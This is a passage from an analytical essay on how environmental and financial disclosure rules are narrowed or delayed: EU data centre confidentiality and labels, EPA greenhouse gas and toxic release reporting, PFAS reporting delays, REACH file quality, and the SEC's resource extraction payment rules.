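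That is close to what EU law already requires. The 2003 directive on environmental information, which implements the convention in the member states, lets authorities refuse a request to protect commercial confidentiality, but they must weigh the public interest in each case. They cannot refuse information on emissions into the environment on this ground. Whether a data centre's electricity or water use counts as an emission is debatable, so the lack of a case-by-case decision looks like the stronger argument. A court would have to settle the question.

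### How much the database holds

The secrecy clause was in force from the first reporting round, so the Commission's worry about operators not reporting can be compared with what happened. Schmidt and Joyner, citing EU data, found that about 770 sites had reported, or 36% of those eligible. That implies about 2,140 eligible sites (770 ÷ 0.36), of which nearly 1,400 had reported nothing. The Commission considers 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the bad data are spread evenly over the sites, reliable data cover about 29% of what the rules require (0.36 × 0.80 = 0.288). This is a rough figure, because one site can report reliable electricity data and poor water data. The EU database does not make any of the data public by site.

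In Mereu's account, 770 is the number of sites that have to report, and an unnamed Commission official said that only half of them did so in 2026, which would be 385. This conflicts with Schmidt and Joyner's reading of the 770 figure, which seems likelier because they give the figure together with the response rate it produces. In both accounts, at least half of the operators that owed a report failed to send one.

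Keeping operators' figures confidential therefore did little to increase compliance. It may have helped somewhat, but nobody knows how many operators would have filed if their figures had been public. Operators can ignore a confidential duty as well as a public one, and the remedy is a fine.

Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who estimates the environmental footprint of AI, told Schmidt and Joyner that "public information is extremely limited" and that producing any numbers takes a lot of effort. Data centre reports would not show the footprint of a particular AI system in any case. The AI Act has a separate provision for developers to document the energy use of their models.

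### A public label for each site

The directive also empowered the Commission to set up a rating scheme for data centres, so some information about individual sites was likely from the start to become public. A technical study began in January 2025. The first draft of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), is dated 26 March 2026, three weeks before Schmidt and Joyner published their investigation, so their article can't have prompted it. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament also pressed for more openness in a letter.

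The March draft rewrote Article 5(5). Authorities would still treat all site data as confidential, except for information on the label "in the form in which it appears on the label". Under that wording, a letter grade shown on the label would be public, but the measurements behind it would stay confidential unless the label printed them too.

Two indicators get a grade from A to G. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, so a score of 1.0 would mean that no energy goes to cooling or power conversion. The draft puts the current European average at about 1.6. Water usage effectiveness is the litres of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. An A requires a score of at most 1.15 for power and 0.10 for water. Sites that score above 1.90 for power or 1.00 for water get a G.

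The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July 2026. According to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the label in that draft also shows, without grades, where the site's energy comes from, whether the site has helped to add new generating capacity, how flexibly it can respond to the grid's needs, and whether it is ready to pass on its waste heat. Mereu describes the A to G rating as covering five metrics, but in the drafts only energy and water efficiency have letters.

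Both grades are ratios, so they do not show totals. Suppose two data centres each take in 0.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour used by their IT equipment, but one's equipment uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year and the other's uses 500 million. They get the same grade, although the first needs 3,000 cubic metres of water a year and the second needs 150,000. The label is useful to a company choosing where to host its servers, but a town worried about its wells needs the total.

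The European Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026 and published it as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It covers individual sites, and the first labels should appear in 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports. Public labels for named sites need an exception to Article 5(5) like the one in the March draft. That article still keeps confidential the rest of what operators file, which Schmidt and Joyner expected to be the vast majority.

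Counted from the day of adoption, the two-month objection period ended on 21 November 2026, unless Parliament or the Council asked for an extension to late January 2027. It is unclear whether either did. If neither objects, the act enters into force 20 days after it appears in the Official Journal. The July draft set 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels, so even a full extension would leave time for the act to enter into force before then.

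The March draft of the reform dropped the indicators on data traffic, on the grounds that the label would not use them and that parts of the industry had trouble reporting them. The directive lists data traffic among the information that operators must publish, so this cut takes reporting below the directive's minimum. The draft also exempted sites that serve only defence and civil protection, but it allowed sites under 500 kilowatts and sites still under construction to report voluntarily and earn a label.

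The drafters also made the energy-source indicator easier to satisfy. A data centre can buy certificates showing that someone generated an equivalent amount of renewable electricity. The July draft accepted certificates from a wider area than the March draft and, for the basic indicator, did not require the power to be generated when the data centre used it. A site could run on gas at night, buy certificates for solar power produced at noon, and still appear to use renewable power over the year. Mereu calls this a critical flaw. A second indicator, for new capacity, does require the times to match, but readers have to know which indicator to check.

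Industry groups complain instead that uniform grades ignore climate and water stress. A site in Seville needs more cooling than one in Stockholm, so its grade may reflect the weather as much as the operator's performance. In response, the March draft provided for a document to accompany the label and put the figures in context.

The label might also change who reports. Under the March draft, only sites that file their data receive one, and Linklaters expects banks, public buyers and other EU laws to use it. An operator that wants cheap green finance or a government contract would then have a reason to file. Publicity, which officials feared would discourage reporting, could encourage it among the most efficient sites. Operators with the worst grades would still have good reason not to file, so reporting would depend heavily on whether member states start to fine those that don't.

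The Commission is meanwhile preparing minimum performance standards. A consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and a legislative proposal is due in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). An authority will need accurate figures from each site to enforce a limit there, and that need could improve the reports more than the label does.

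### Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States

The US duty began much more openly and may end more abruptly. In a spending act for 2008, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require reports of greenhouse gas emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy". The EPA's 2009 rule created the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program and set the threshold for most kinds of facility at 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, roughly what 5,000 cars emit. The agency expected reports from about 10,000 facilities, which accounted for around 85% of national emissions. Congress had not specified a threshold, so the EPA did not weaken the statute by choosing 25,000 tons.

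Anyone can look up the emissions of a named power plant or factory on the EPA's website. The Clean Air Act protects trade secrets in companies' reports but makes an exception for emission data, so the EPA could not have written a clause like Article 5(5) for that data. In 2011, after US companies objected that competitors could learn from some of the inputs to their emission calculations, the agency postponed the reporting of those inputs but kept the emission totals public. Irion wanted a similarly narrow exception in Europe.

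The program grew at first. The EPA added most oil and gas operations in 2010, and in 2022 Congress created a charge on that industry's methane, to be calculated from the companies' reports. In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of source, including power plants, refineries, cement works and landfills. It also proposed to suspend reporting for most oil and gas operations until the 2034 reporting year. Congress had already postponed the methane charge to the same year.

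The agency argued that the reports led to no regulation and brought no material benefit to health or the environment, and it estimated savings of up to $2.4 billion. The argument would have some force if nobody used the figures, but investors, state governments and researchers do. Some reporting companies also relied on the program to support their claims for a federal tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground.

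Companies must keep reporting under the 2009 rule until a final rule that ends the duty takes effect. Because the EPA had to publish the cut as a proposal first, the people who use the reports had warning of it. In the European case, the new paragraph was adopted two months after the consultation ended, and few people outside the industry noticed it for two years.

An August 2026 proposal would make the disclosure of minor sources of air pollution voluntary. Under the Clean Air Act, a minor source emits less than the threshold for a major source, which is 100 tons a year for many pollutants. One minor source rarely matters much, but a neighbourhood can have dozens. Voluntary disclosure would also make the remaining data harder to use, because the sources with the lowest emissions have the most reason to file, and a reader can't tell whether a site that didn't file is clean. The EU's label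 scheme also uses voluntary reporting, but to add small data centres that never had a duty to report.

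## What happened to chemical reporting when thresholds and exemptions changed?

The EPA has tried before to spare small polluters from detailed reports. In December 2006 it raised the limit below which a factory could file a short certificate instead of a full account of its toxic releases, but Congress restored the old limit just over two years later. In December 2019 Congress ordered reports on PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, but no company has yet had to file one.

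### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A month later Americans learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires factories to report their toxic releases each year. The EPA must publish the reports, which it does in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

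The law covers plants in listed industries with at least ten employees. A plant must report on each listed chemical that it makes or processes above a yearly threshold, usually 25,000 pounds, or otherwise uses above 10,000 pounds. In *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the list at 581 chemicals and 30 groups of chemicals. In 2005, 23,461 plants filed nearly 90,000 forms.

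About 79,000 of those were Form R, the detailed version. A plant fills in one for each chemical, listing the pounds it released into the air, into each named stream, underground and onto land. It also reports the amounts it recycled, burned or treated, where it sent waste, and any steps it took to pollute less. Form A, which the EPA introduced in 1995 for small amounts, names the plant, its parent company and the chemical but gives no quantities.

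People visited the inventory's database 829,682 times in the year to March 2007. The tax authorities used it to find companies that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, Ohio checked it against pollution permits to choose plants to inspect, and labour unions cited it when they asked for safer workplaces.

### How the EPA raised the limit

Until 2006 a plant could use Form A for a chemical if its releases and other waste came to no more than 500 pounds a year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve federal paperwork, had been pressing the EPA to cut the burden on industry. In December 2004 a group of EPA staff listed five ways to do so, including raising the limit to 5,000 pounds. They soon dropped that option because of its effect on the inventory.

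Senior managers brought back the 5,000-pound limit. According to GAO, slides for a briefing of the EPA's head described it as OMB's preferred option, and the EPA had promised OMB a cut in the reporting burden by the end of 2006. In June 2005 the agency's offices met to approve a draft that did not contain the higher limit, so the offices that relied on the data never had a chance to object to it. Staff finished the economic analysis, which put no value on the information the public would lose, just before the head of the EPA signed the proposal that September.

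The EPA received more than 100,000 comments, about 5,000 of them distinct. Roughly 30 supported the changes. The financial regulators discussed earlier also received thousands of critical letters from the public, with little visible effect, but the EPA made some concessions. It dropped a separate plan to let plants report every other year, and it lowered the new limit. The final rule of 22 December 2006 allowed plants to use Form A for up to 2,000 pounds of releases, as long as their total waste, including what they recycled or treated, did not exceed 5,000 pounds.

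The regulator tightened the rule in response to criticism of its proposal, but the final version still allowed four times the releases that the previous limit did.

The rule also allowed plants to use Form A for the most persistent toxic chemicals, such as lead and mercury, but only if they released none of the chemical and managed no more than 500 pounds of it as other waste. EPA staff were comfortable with this change. The public would lose figures on recycling and treatment but not on releases.

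### Who would lose what

The EPA argued that the change was tiny, since it affected 0.14% of the pounds that plants released nationwide. The 1986 law gave this argument some support, because it allows the EPA to change reporting thresholds if the reports still cover a substantial majority of a chemical's total releases. But the law applies this test to each chemical separately, and GAO found that for some chemicals no plant would have to file a Form R any longer.

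National totals also hide local effects, because a few very large plants account for most of the pounds. GAO estimated that plants could switch about 22,200 Form Rs, or 28% of the total, to Form A. Some 3,565 plants could stop reporting any quantities. One was a petroleum storage terminal in Los Angeles County that released less than 2,000 pounds each of 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene, which causes cancer.

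These figures overstate the rule's effect. Of the 22,200 forms, about 10,500 already qualified for Form A under the old limit, but the plants had chosen to file the detailed version. The rule made about 11,700 more eligible. Plants had been using Form A for only 54% of the reports that qualified, often filing the detailed version because they wanted to show progress or already had the figures. If they had used Form A at the same rate for the newly eligible reports, the public would have lost about 6,300 detailed reports, or 8% of the total. GAO declined to make such a forecast because it requires too many assumptions, and the true number could well be higher.

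The EPA's count avoids the overlap, but it also assumes that every eligible plant would switch. In its April 2009 rule, the agency reported that 4,246 postal areas, nearly half of those with any Form R, had at least one report that newly qualified for the short form (EPA, 2009). In 557 of these areas, every report did. People there could have lost all the detailed figures on their local plants, although the rule that widened eligibility affected 0.14% of the nation's releases.

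The EPA estimated that the changes would save plants about $6 million a year, or 3% of the time they spent on the inventory. GAO thought this too high because it relied on old estimates of how long the forms take. EPA staff had wanted to use 14.5 hours for an ordinary Form R from a plant that had filed before. OMB insisted on 25.2 hours, from a 1998 survey of 18 plants, although 116 newer observations were available. An internal EPA memo criticized OMB as "outcome-oriented". OMB objected to GAO's account of its role, and GAO accepted that OMB had not necessarily raised the official estimates above earlier ones. OMB had approved smaller reductions in the estimates than the EPA requested.

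A later engineering study for the EPA implied savings about a quarter lower, or roughly $4.5 million. The agency's free reporting software was already saving plants about $11.7 million a year without removing any figures from the database.

The EPA also argued that a higher limit would encourage plants to pollute less, since a plant just above it could cut its releases to qualify for the shorter form. GAO replied that the higher limit would also give plants an incentive to pollute more. A plant that released 100 pounds and treated 400 could stop treating the waste, release all 500 pounds and still file Form A. Neither the EPA nor GAO had data on how plants would behave.

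### One plant under three sets of rules

A hypothetical plant uses 40,000 pounds of an ordinary listed solvent a year and releases 1,500 pounds of it: 1,000 into the air, 300 into a river and 200 into its own landfill. It has no other solvent waste.

| Period | Limit for Form A | What the plant must file | What a neighbour can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 500 pounds of releases and other waste combined | Form R | 1,000 pounds to air, 300 to the river, 200 to land |
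| Under the rule (reports for 2006 and 2007) | 2,000 pounds of releases, and 5,000 pounds of waste in all | Form A is enough | Somewhere between 0 and 2,000 pounds |
| After the reversal (reports for 2008 onwards) | 500 pounds combined, as before | Form R | The same three figures as before the rule |

The EPA used the midpoint of the range in its database totals, so this plant's releases would count as 1,000 pounds in the middle period. They would still count as 1,000 if they rose to 1,900 pounds or fell to 100, and a neighbour could not tell which had happened. If the plant had recycled another 4,000 pounds of solvent, its total waste would have been 5,500 pounds, over the second limit, and it would have had to file a Form R throughout.

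### How Congress restored the old limit

When the EPA refused to redo its analysis, GAO suggested that Congress might reverse the 2006 rule by law. Bills to do so had been pending since early 2007. Congress reversed the rule in a large spending act of 11 March 2009, one section of which barred the EPA from spending money on the rule and declared that it had "no force or effect". Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009) attributes the section to Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey. GAO later credited the change in large part to its own work.

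The EPA restored the old text on 27 April 2009, effective the same day. It did not ask for comments because Congress had required the change. A plant that had already submitted a Form A for 2008 on or after 11 March had to check whether it still qualified to use that form and, if not, file the detailed Form R. The EPA estimated that restoring the detailed reports would cost industry about $7.4 million a year, or $538 a form.

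The restoration did not apply to the reports for 2006 and 2007, so the plants that used the short form in those years left a permanent gap in the data. Congress restored the old limit only "until any future action taken by the Administrator", so the EPA may raise it again through an ordinary rule.

### PFAS: a report that keeps moving

Manufacturers have used PFAS for decades in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. The chemicals hardly break down, and studies have linked several of them to health problems. In the defence budget act for 2020, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, to require the EPA to write a rule collecting what companies know about PFAS. The rule must cover "each person who has manufactured" a PFAS "in any year since January 1, 2011", as quoted in EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission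 Period* (2026). Importing counts as manufacturing.

The October 2023 rule interpreted those words broadly. It covered 2011 to 2022, set no minimum amount, and included companies that had only imported finished goods containing PFAS. Companies had to report each chemical's identity, uses, volumes, by-products, and effects on health and the environment, along with worker exposure and disposal methods. Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, puts the expected cost to companies at nearly a billion dollars.

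This is a single report on past years, unlike the inventory's yearly forms. The EPA has now moved the opening date three times.

| EPA decision | Date on which companies can start to file | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 12 November 2024 | (original date) |
| September 2024 | 11 July 2025 | The online filing system was not ready |
| May 2025 | 13 April 2026 | The system was still not ready, and the EPA planned to change the rule |
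| April 2026 | 31 January 2027, or 60 days after a new rule on exemptions takes effect, if that is earlier | The EPA needed time to answer comments and finish the new rule |

The first delay came under President Biden and the other two under President Trump. The technical problem was real, and Congress gave the EPA $17 million in 2025 to update the system, according to Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*. The EPA attributed the first delay to "budgetary constraints". By April 2026, the agency was delaying mainly because it wanted to settle who would be exempt before anyone had to file.

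The agency published the third delay on 13 April 2026, the day filing was due to open. The usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect does not apply to a rule that relieves companies of a requirement, so an agency can postpone a duty much faster than it can impose one. Democratic senators tried to undo the delay with a resolution, which the Senate rejected by 50 to 48 on 5 August. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the resolution.

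In the first section's example, a two-year delay to a quarterly duty meant that Alder never produced 144 figures. Delaying a PFAS report loses less information, because the report still has to cover the same twelve years. But staff leave and companies discard old files. The rule requires only information that a company knows or can reasonably find out, so companies may have less to report about 2011 in 2027 than they would have had in 2024.

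### The proposed exemptions

In November 2025 the EPA proposed to remove six kinds of PFAS from the duty, which Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, lists as follows:

- PFAS in imported articles, meaning finished goods such as a waterproof jacket
- PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less in a mixture or product
- by-products, which form while a company is making something else
- impurities
- chemicals for research and development
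- non-isolated intermediates, which form and react away inside the equipment

The proposal would also shorten the filing period from six months to three, according to Mondaq's *Companies Need to Know These Key Exemptions in EPA's Proposed Revision*. Hogan Lovells' *EPA proposes major PFAS reporting relief* notes that the EPA asked whether the concentration limit should be 1% instead. The proposal followed opposition from manufacturers and importers, according to Jones Day's *EPA Extends Date for Required PFAS Reporting* (2026).

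The EPA had planned to issue a final rule on the exemptions in June but appears not to have done so by late November 2026. The April decision changed only the dates, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, and on 20 November Bergeson still described the exemptions as proposed.

A new rule would have had to take effect by 1 December 2026 for its 60 days to run out before the fallback date of 31 January 2027. Without a new rule or another delay, filing opens on that date under the full 2023 rule, with no exemptions. Part of the preamble to the April decision implies that filing will wait for the new rule, but the binding text sets the fixed date. Many importers of finished goods presumably hope they will never have to file.

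### Are the exempted data worth having?

The EPA argues that the 2023 rule requires companies to report some data twice and other data they do not have. When a company makes one PFAS and another forms as a by-product, the report on the main chemical already covers the by-product, so a separate report adds little. An importer of jackets seldom knows what is in the coating. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA, as far as feasible, to apply its reporting duties only to people likely to have relevant information. JD Supra's *EPA Proposes to Narrow Scope of TSCA* quotes the agency's claim that the exemptions keep the focus on PFAS "with greater commercial relevance and potential exposure pathways". The exemptions also match those in the EPA's regular survey of chemical production.

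The EPA itself answered much of this in 2023, when it explained that the rule was meant to improve its knowledge of PFAS, some of which are dangerous to health, and that many of the usual exemptions were therefore not warranted. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Rule Narrowing Scope of PFAS Reporting* (2025) quotes this explanation. The rule also does not require importers to test their goods. An importer that cannot reasonably find out what a coating contains may say so on a shorter form. The main burden is asking hundreds of suppliers about products from as long ago as 2011, and the EPA fairly points out that many of them will not reply.

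The claim about duplicate data is only partly true. If a PFAS forms as a by-product when a factory makes something that is not a PFAS, there is no main report that would include it. By-products are also likely to leave the site in waste or wastewater, which is how neighbours come into contact with them.

A concentration limit is a poor substitute for a limit on quantity. A company importing 5,000 tonnes of a liquid coating that is 0.1% PFAS would bring in five tonnes of PFAS without having to report it. A company importing two tonnes of a concentrate that is half PFAS would have to report, although it would bring in only one tonne. If the limit were 1%, the first company could bring in 50 tonnes of PFAS in the same amount of coating without reporting it.

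Most of the exemptions would erode the duty by the first section's test, because companies that made a PFAS would no longer have to report it, although the statute covers "each person" who did. The exemption for imported goods is the most debatable, and it would also relieve the most companies. The words the EPA quotes from the statute refer to manufacturing a chemical and do not mention goods that contain one, so the agency could argue that in 2023 it went further than Congress required and is now returning to the text. Companies that produce by-products and intermediates have plainly made the chemical themselves. To exempt them, the EPA has to rely on the instruction to ask only people likely to have relevant information, but a manufacturer usually knows a good deal about what its own equipment produces.

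### REACH: the duty stayed, and the files were thin

The EU's main law on industrial chemicals, the REACH regulation of 2006, has had a different problem. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and provide data on its uses and hazards. The required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and a company may not sell the substance without registering it. Companies had to register existing substances by deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. The tonnage thresholds did not change during that time.

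The law made it easier to check whether a company had filed than whether its file was any good. ECHA checks each new file for completeness, but the regulation excludes data quality from that check. In the early years, software did most of the checking. A company could replace a toxicity study with an argument that the study was unnecessary, or with results from a similar substance, and the software would accept the file as complete.

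Such substitutes for testing can be legitimate. Under REACH, companies may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, and data on a closely related chemical can be good evidence. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the German Environment Agency examined how companies had used these substitutes in the files for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, where the requirements are strictest. In their results, published in 2018, about a third of the files failed at least one of the requirements checked, and many others needed closer study before they could be judged. ECHA has found important data missing from most of the files it checked, but it picks files that look doubtful, so its failure rate doesn't represent all files.

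The duty had not shrunk in any of the five ways. The same companies owed the same data on the same schedule, yet the public and the regulator knew less than the law intended. Someone who tracked only the legal texts would have missed the problem and seen no change until 2020, when the rules became stricter.

ECHA's staff began reviewing parts of new files by hand in 2016. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must check in depth from 5% to 20%, with a deadline at the end of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and the end of 2027 for the rest. The Commission also set time limits for companies to update outdated files, which many companies had left untouched for years. ECHA met the 2023 target. When it finds a gap, it orders the missing study, which can take years, and the company can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime.

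## What did courts, Congress and regulators do to US financial disclosure rules?

In 2009 Congress cancelled an agency rule that had let factories report less about their toxic waste. In 2017 it cancelled an SEC rule that would have made oil, gas and mining companies report more about their payments to governments. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, requires those reports. The SEC wrote the rule three times, and the first reports were due in September 2024, more than fourteen years after the law passed.

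Section 1504 covers companies that file annual reports with the SEC and explore for, extract, process or export oil, gas or minerals. Each year they must report the type and total amount of the taxes, royalties, licence fees, bonuses and similar payments they make to governments, for each project and each government. Many countries rich in oil or minerals stay poor, partly because officials steal or waste the income. If villagers know that a mine paid $10 million in royalties, they can ask where the money went.

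Congress left three terms open, and companies and campaigners fought over them for the next decade. It did not define a "project". It exempted payments too small to matter but set no threshold. It also told the SEC to publish a "compilation" of the reports online, as far as practicable, without making clear whether the public would see each company's own report.

### The first rule and the court

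The SEC missed its April 2011 deadline and adopted a rule in August 2012. The rule made every report public and allowed no exemptions. The SEC left "project" undefined but explained that a company's contract with a government would generally show what counted as one. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, sued with the US Chamber of Commerce and two other groups.

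On 2 July 2013 a federal district court in Washington vacated (cancelled) the rule and sent the SEC back to start again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conflict Minerals and Resource Extraction* (2015), one of the two errors the judge found was that the SEC thought the statute obliged it to publish each company's report. The judge examined what "compilation" can mean and decided that Congress had left the choice to the SEC. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, but only if the agency had used its own judgment. The SEC had not used its judgment because it believed the statute left it no choice.

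The SEC's other error was refusing an exemption for countries that ban such disclosures. Companies had warned that Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar had such bans, and that losing business there could cost them billions of dollars. The SEC argued that an exemption would be inconsistent with the statute and might encourage other countries to pass similar bans. The judge answered that every exemption is inconsistent with the duty it relaxes, and that the SEC could have limited this one to the four countries.

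The ruling mainly delayed public reporting, because the SEC could adopt the same requirement again with better reasons. The SEC chose not to appeal, and two years later it had still not proposed a replacement. The charity Oxfam America sued over the delay, and in September 2015 a federal court in Massachusetts found that the SEC had acted unlawfully and ordered it to set an expedited schedule. The SEC proposed a new rule that December and adopted it on 27 June 2016, again requiring public reports.

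Another Dodd-Frank provision, Section 1502, makes publicly traded companies report whether certain minerals in their products, such as gold, came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. An appeals court upheld most of the SEC's rule implementing it, but in 2014, and again in 2015, it struck down the requirement to describe some products as "not found to be DRC conflict free". The court ruled that this forced companies to speak against their will and so violated the First Amendment. SEC staff told companies to leave out the label and report the rest. In 2017, however, the staff added that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the detailed report altogether. This made the most demanding part of the rule optional in practice, though the rule's text had barely changed.

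### How Congress can cancel a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each final rule to Congress, which then has 60 days in session to pass a resolution of disapproval. If Congress adjourns for good before the 60 days run out, the next Congress gets a new period. A new Congress and president can therefore overturn a rule issued in the last months of the previous presidency. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. If the president signs it, the law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect. The agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless a later law authorises it.

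Before 2017 Congress had used this power successfully only once, in 2001, against a rule on workplace injuries. The SEC's rule was vulnerable because the 60 days had not run out when the old Congress adjourned, according to Grabar, Bell and Janda's *SEC Resource Extraction Payments Final Rule*. In the new Congress, the Senate approved the resolution by 52 votes to 47, and President Trump signed it on 14 February 2017.

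Supporters argued that the rule would cost companies up to $591 million a year, put about 10,000 jobs at risk and hand valuable information to state-owned rivals in China and Russia. The resolution did not repeal section 1504 itself. Jeb Hensarling, who argued for the resolution in the House, said he wished it did, but a repeal bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Six senators who voted for the resolution wrote that they strongly supported anticorruption policies and were committed to transparency in line with European standards. Section 1504 still required the SEC to write a rule, but the SEC could not write the same one again.

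### What changed in the 2020 rule

The SEC adopted its third version on 16 December 2020 by three votes to two. The table compares the three rules.

| | 2012 rule | 2016 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a project | No definition; the contract is the usual guide | Work under a single contract, licence, lease or similar agreement | Work on one type of resource, by one method, in one state or province; companies may combine resources and methods |
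| Is each company's report public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemptions | None | None for foreign bans, but companies could apply case by case; a delay for exploration payments | Foreign bans; older contracts that forbid disclosure; most small and recently listed companies; also case by case; the same delay for exploration |
| Filed or furnished | Filed | Filed | Furnished |
| Deadline after the financial year | 150 days | 150 days | 270 days |
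| What happened to it | A court vacated it in July 2013 | Congress disapproved it in February 2017 | First reports fell due in September 2024 |

Whether a company "files" or "furnishes" a report affects who can sue. Under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, investors who lose money because they relied on a false statement in a filed document can claim damages from the company. A furnished document does not carry that liability, although the general ban on securities fraud still applies. It is also left out of the documents a company uses to sell new shares, which carry stricter liability.

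The SEC changed its definition of a project because it could not issue a substantially similar rule. The Congressional Review Act does not define "substantially", and no court had interpreted the phrase. According to the SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), the agency used the dictionary meaning, "to a large degree", and concluded that companies' actual disclosures had to differ. Campaigners had suggested revising the cost estimates or some secondary provisions, but the SEC thought this would leave the reports almost unchanged. In its view, only two choices mattered enough: whether the public could see which company had paid, and how narrowly to define a project. It considered anonymous totals the more damaging change, so it kept the names and defined projects more broadly.

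Suppose a company runs three gold mines in one province under three contracts, and pays the national government royalties of $6 million, $5 million and $1 million. Under the 2016 rule it would publish all three figures, and people near the third mine could ask why its royalties were so low. Under the 2020 rule it can publish a single figure of $12 million, and could also include royalties from a copper mine in that total.

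The API had suggested a similar definition in 2013, but the SEC rejected it in 2016 and took up the idea only after Congress gave it a legal reason to change its approach. By contrast, Microsoft and DigitalEurope got their confidentiality clause into the EU's data centre rules within months.

Campaigners also won some changes. The 2019 proposal would have exempted projects with payments below $750,000 and, in the remaining projects, individual payments below $150,000. The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a non-profit, tested these thresholds on companies' published reports from Europe and Canada and found that they would exclude nearly half of all projects. The SEC returned to $100,000, the threshold in both earlier rules. It also required companies to identify each local government they paid, where the proposal had allowed a description such as "county". It shortened the reporting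 deadline, which would have been fifteen months under the proposal for a company whose financial year ends in December.

### The majority and the dissenters

The SEC chairman, Jay Clayton, said meeting both laws at once "was not a straightforward task". The majority argued that Congress wanted the public to know how much companies paid and which governments received it, and that the new rule still showed this. It rejected the wider aims the SEC had adopted in 2016, such as helping citizens check that companies pay what they owe. It reasoned that nobody can check this without also seeing the contract. That argument is fair for countries that keep contracts secret, but weaker for members of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a voluntary coalition of governments, companies and campaigners that requires its member countries to publish contracts signed since 2021.

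Some countries give a share of their drilling and mining income to the places where companies drill or mine. The majority suggested that people there could add up all reported payments to the national government and apply the percentage in their law. This works if the law gives them a fixed share of the national total, but a village entitled to a percentage of the royalties from the nearest mine needs the figure for that mine.

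Both Democratic commissioners dissented. In the SEC's *Statement on Rules Governing the Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers*, Allison Herren Lee argued that the Congressional Review Act had left section 1504 fully in force, so the SEC could not use it to justify defeating the section's purpose. In 2016 the SEC had called disclosure by contract necessary for fighting corruption. Lee also rejected the majority's view that the reports were not meant for investors. Congress had found in 2010 that the risks from secretive governments "are material to investors", and some investors already used contract-level figures from Europe to model companies' cash flow. The majority replied that investors could not value a project from these payments alone, since companies need not publish the project's revenue or labour costs.

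The SEC majority had a reasonable case that it needed to change the reports themselves, although the SEC admitted that the Congressional Review Act did not require this particular definition. Its case for the other changes is weaker. The SEC said the new definition was enough to satisfy the Act's bar, and it no longer relied on the costs that members of Congress had feared, but it still exempted smaller companies, left out payments by some joint ventures, reduced liability and extended the deadline. It defended these as separate policy choices, and it had a reasonable argument for exempting smaller companies, because the fixed cost of a reporting system weighs more heavily on them.

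The reporting companies disagreed with one another. Ten wrote to the SEC, by Lee's count, and eight wanted rules in line with the international standard. Six objected to the different definition of a project. Large companies such as BP and Total already reported by contract in Europe and wanted their competitors to do the same. They behaved like the food companies that pushed to extend nutrition labels to exempt sectors, while their trade association asked for less disclosure.

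The exemption for small companies weakens the duty, because section 1504 applies to every company that files annual reports and extracts resources. The SEC counted 678 companies that might have payments to report and exempted 252 of them, or 37%. It is harder to say whether the new definition of a project also weakens the duty, because Congress never defined the word. In ordinary speech it would be odd to call three separate mines one project, and the new definition clearly requires less detail than the 2016 rule did.

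### The same reports in Europe and Canada

While the SEC rewrote its rule, other governments put similar ones into effect. The EU and Norway passed their laws in 2013, the United Kingdom in 2014 and Canada in 2015. Companies there publish their payments under their own names for each contract, and may combine contracts only if they are closely linked. The laws cover large private companies as well as listed ones, and they have no exemption for countries that ban disclosure.

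Opponents in the United States had predicted that companies would lose business and pay heavily to comply. Elise Bean, a former Senate investigator, told the SEC in 2020 that nearly 800 companies had reported for several years and that no country had expelled any of them for doing so. A 2018 European Commission review, quoted in the SEC dissent, found that EU companies had kept or increased their presence in the countries where they worked and none had reported material losses from the duty. The SEC's majority also knew of no evidence of serious harm to competition. A company might not disclose that it had lost a contract, but at least one clear case would probably have emerged among hundreds of companies over several years.

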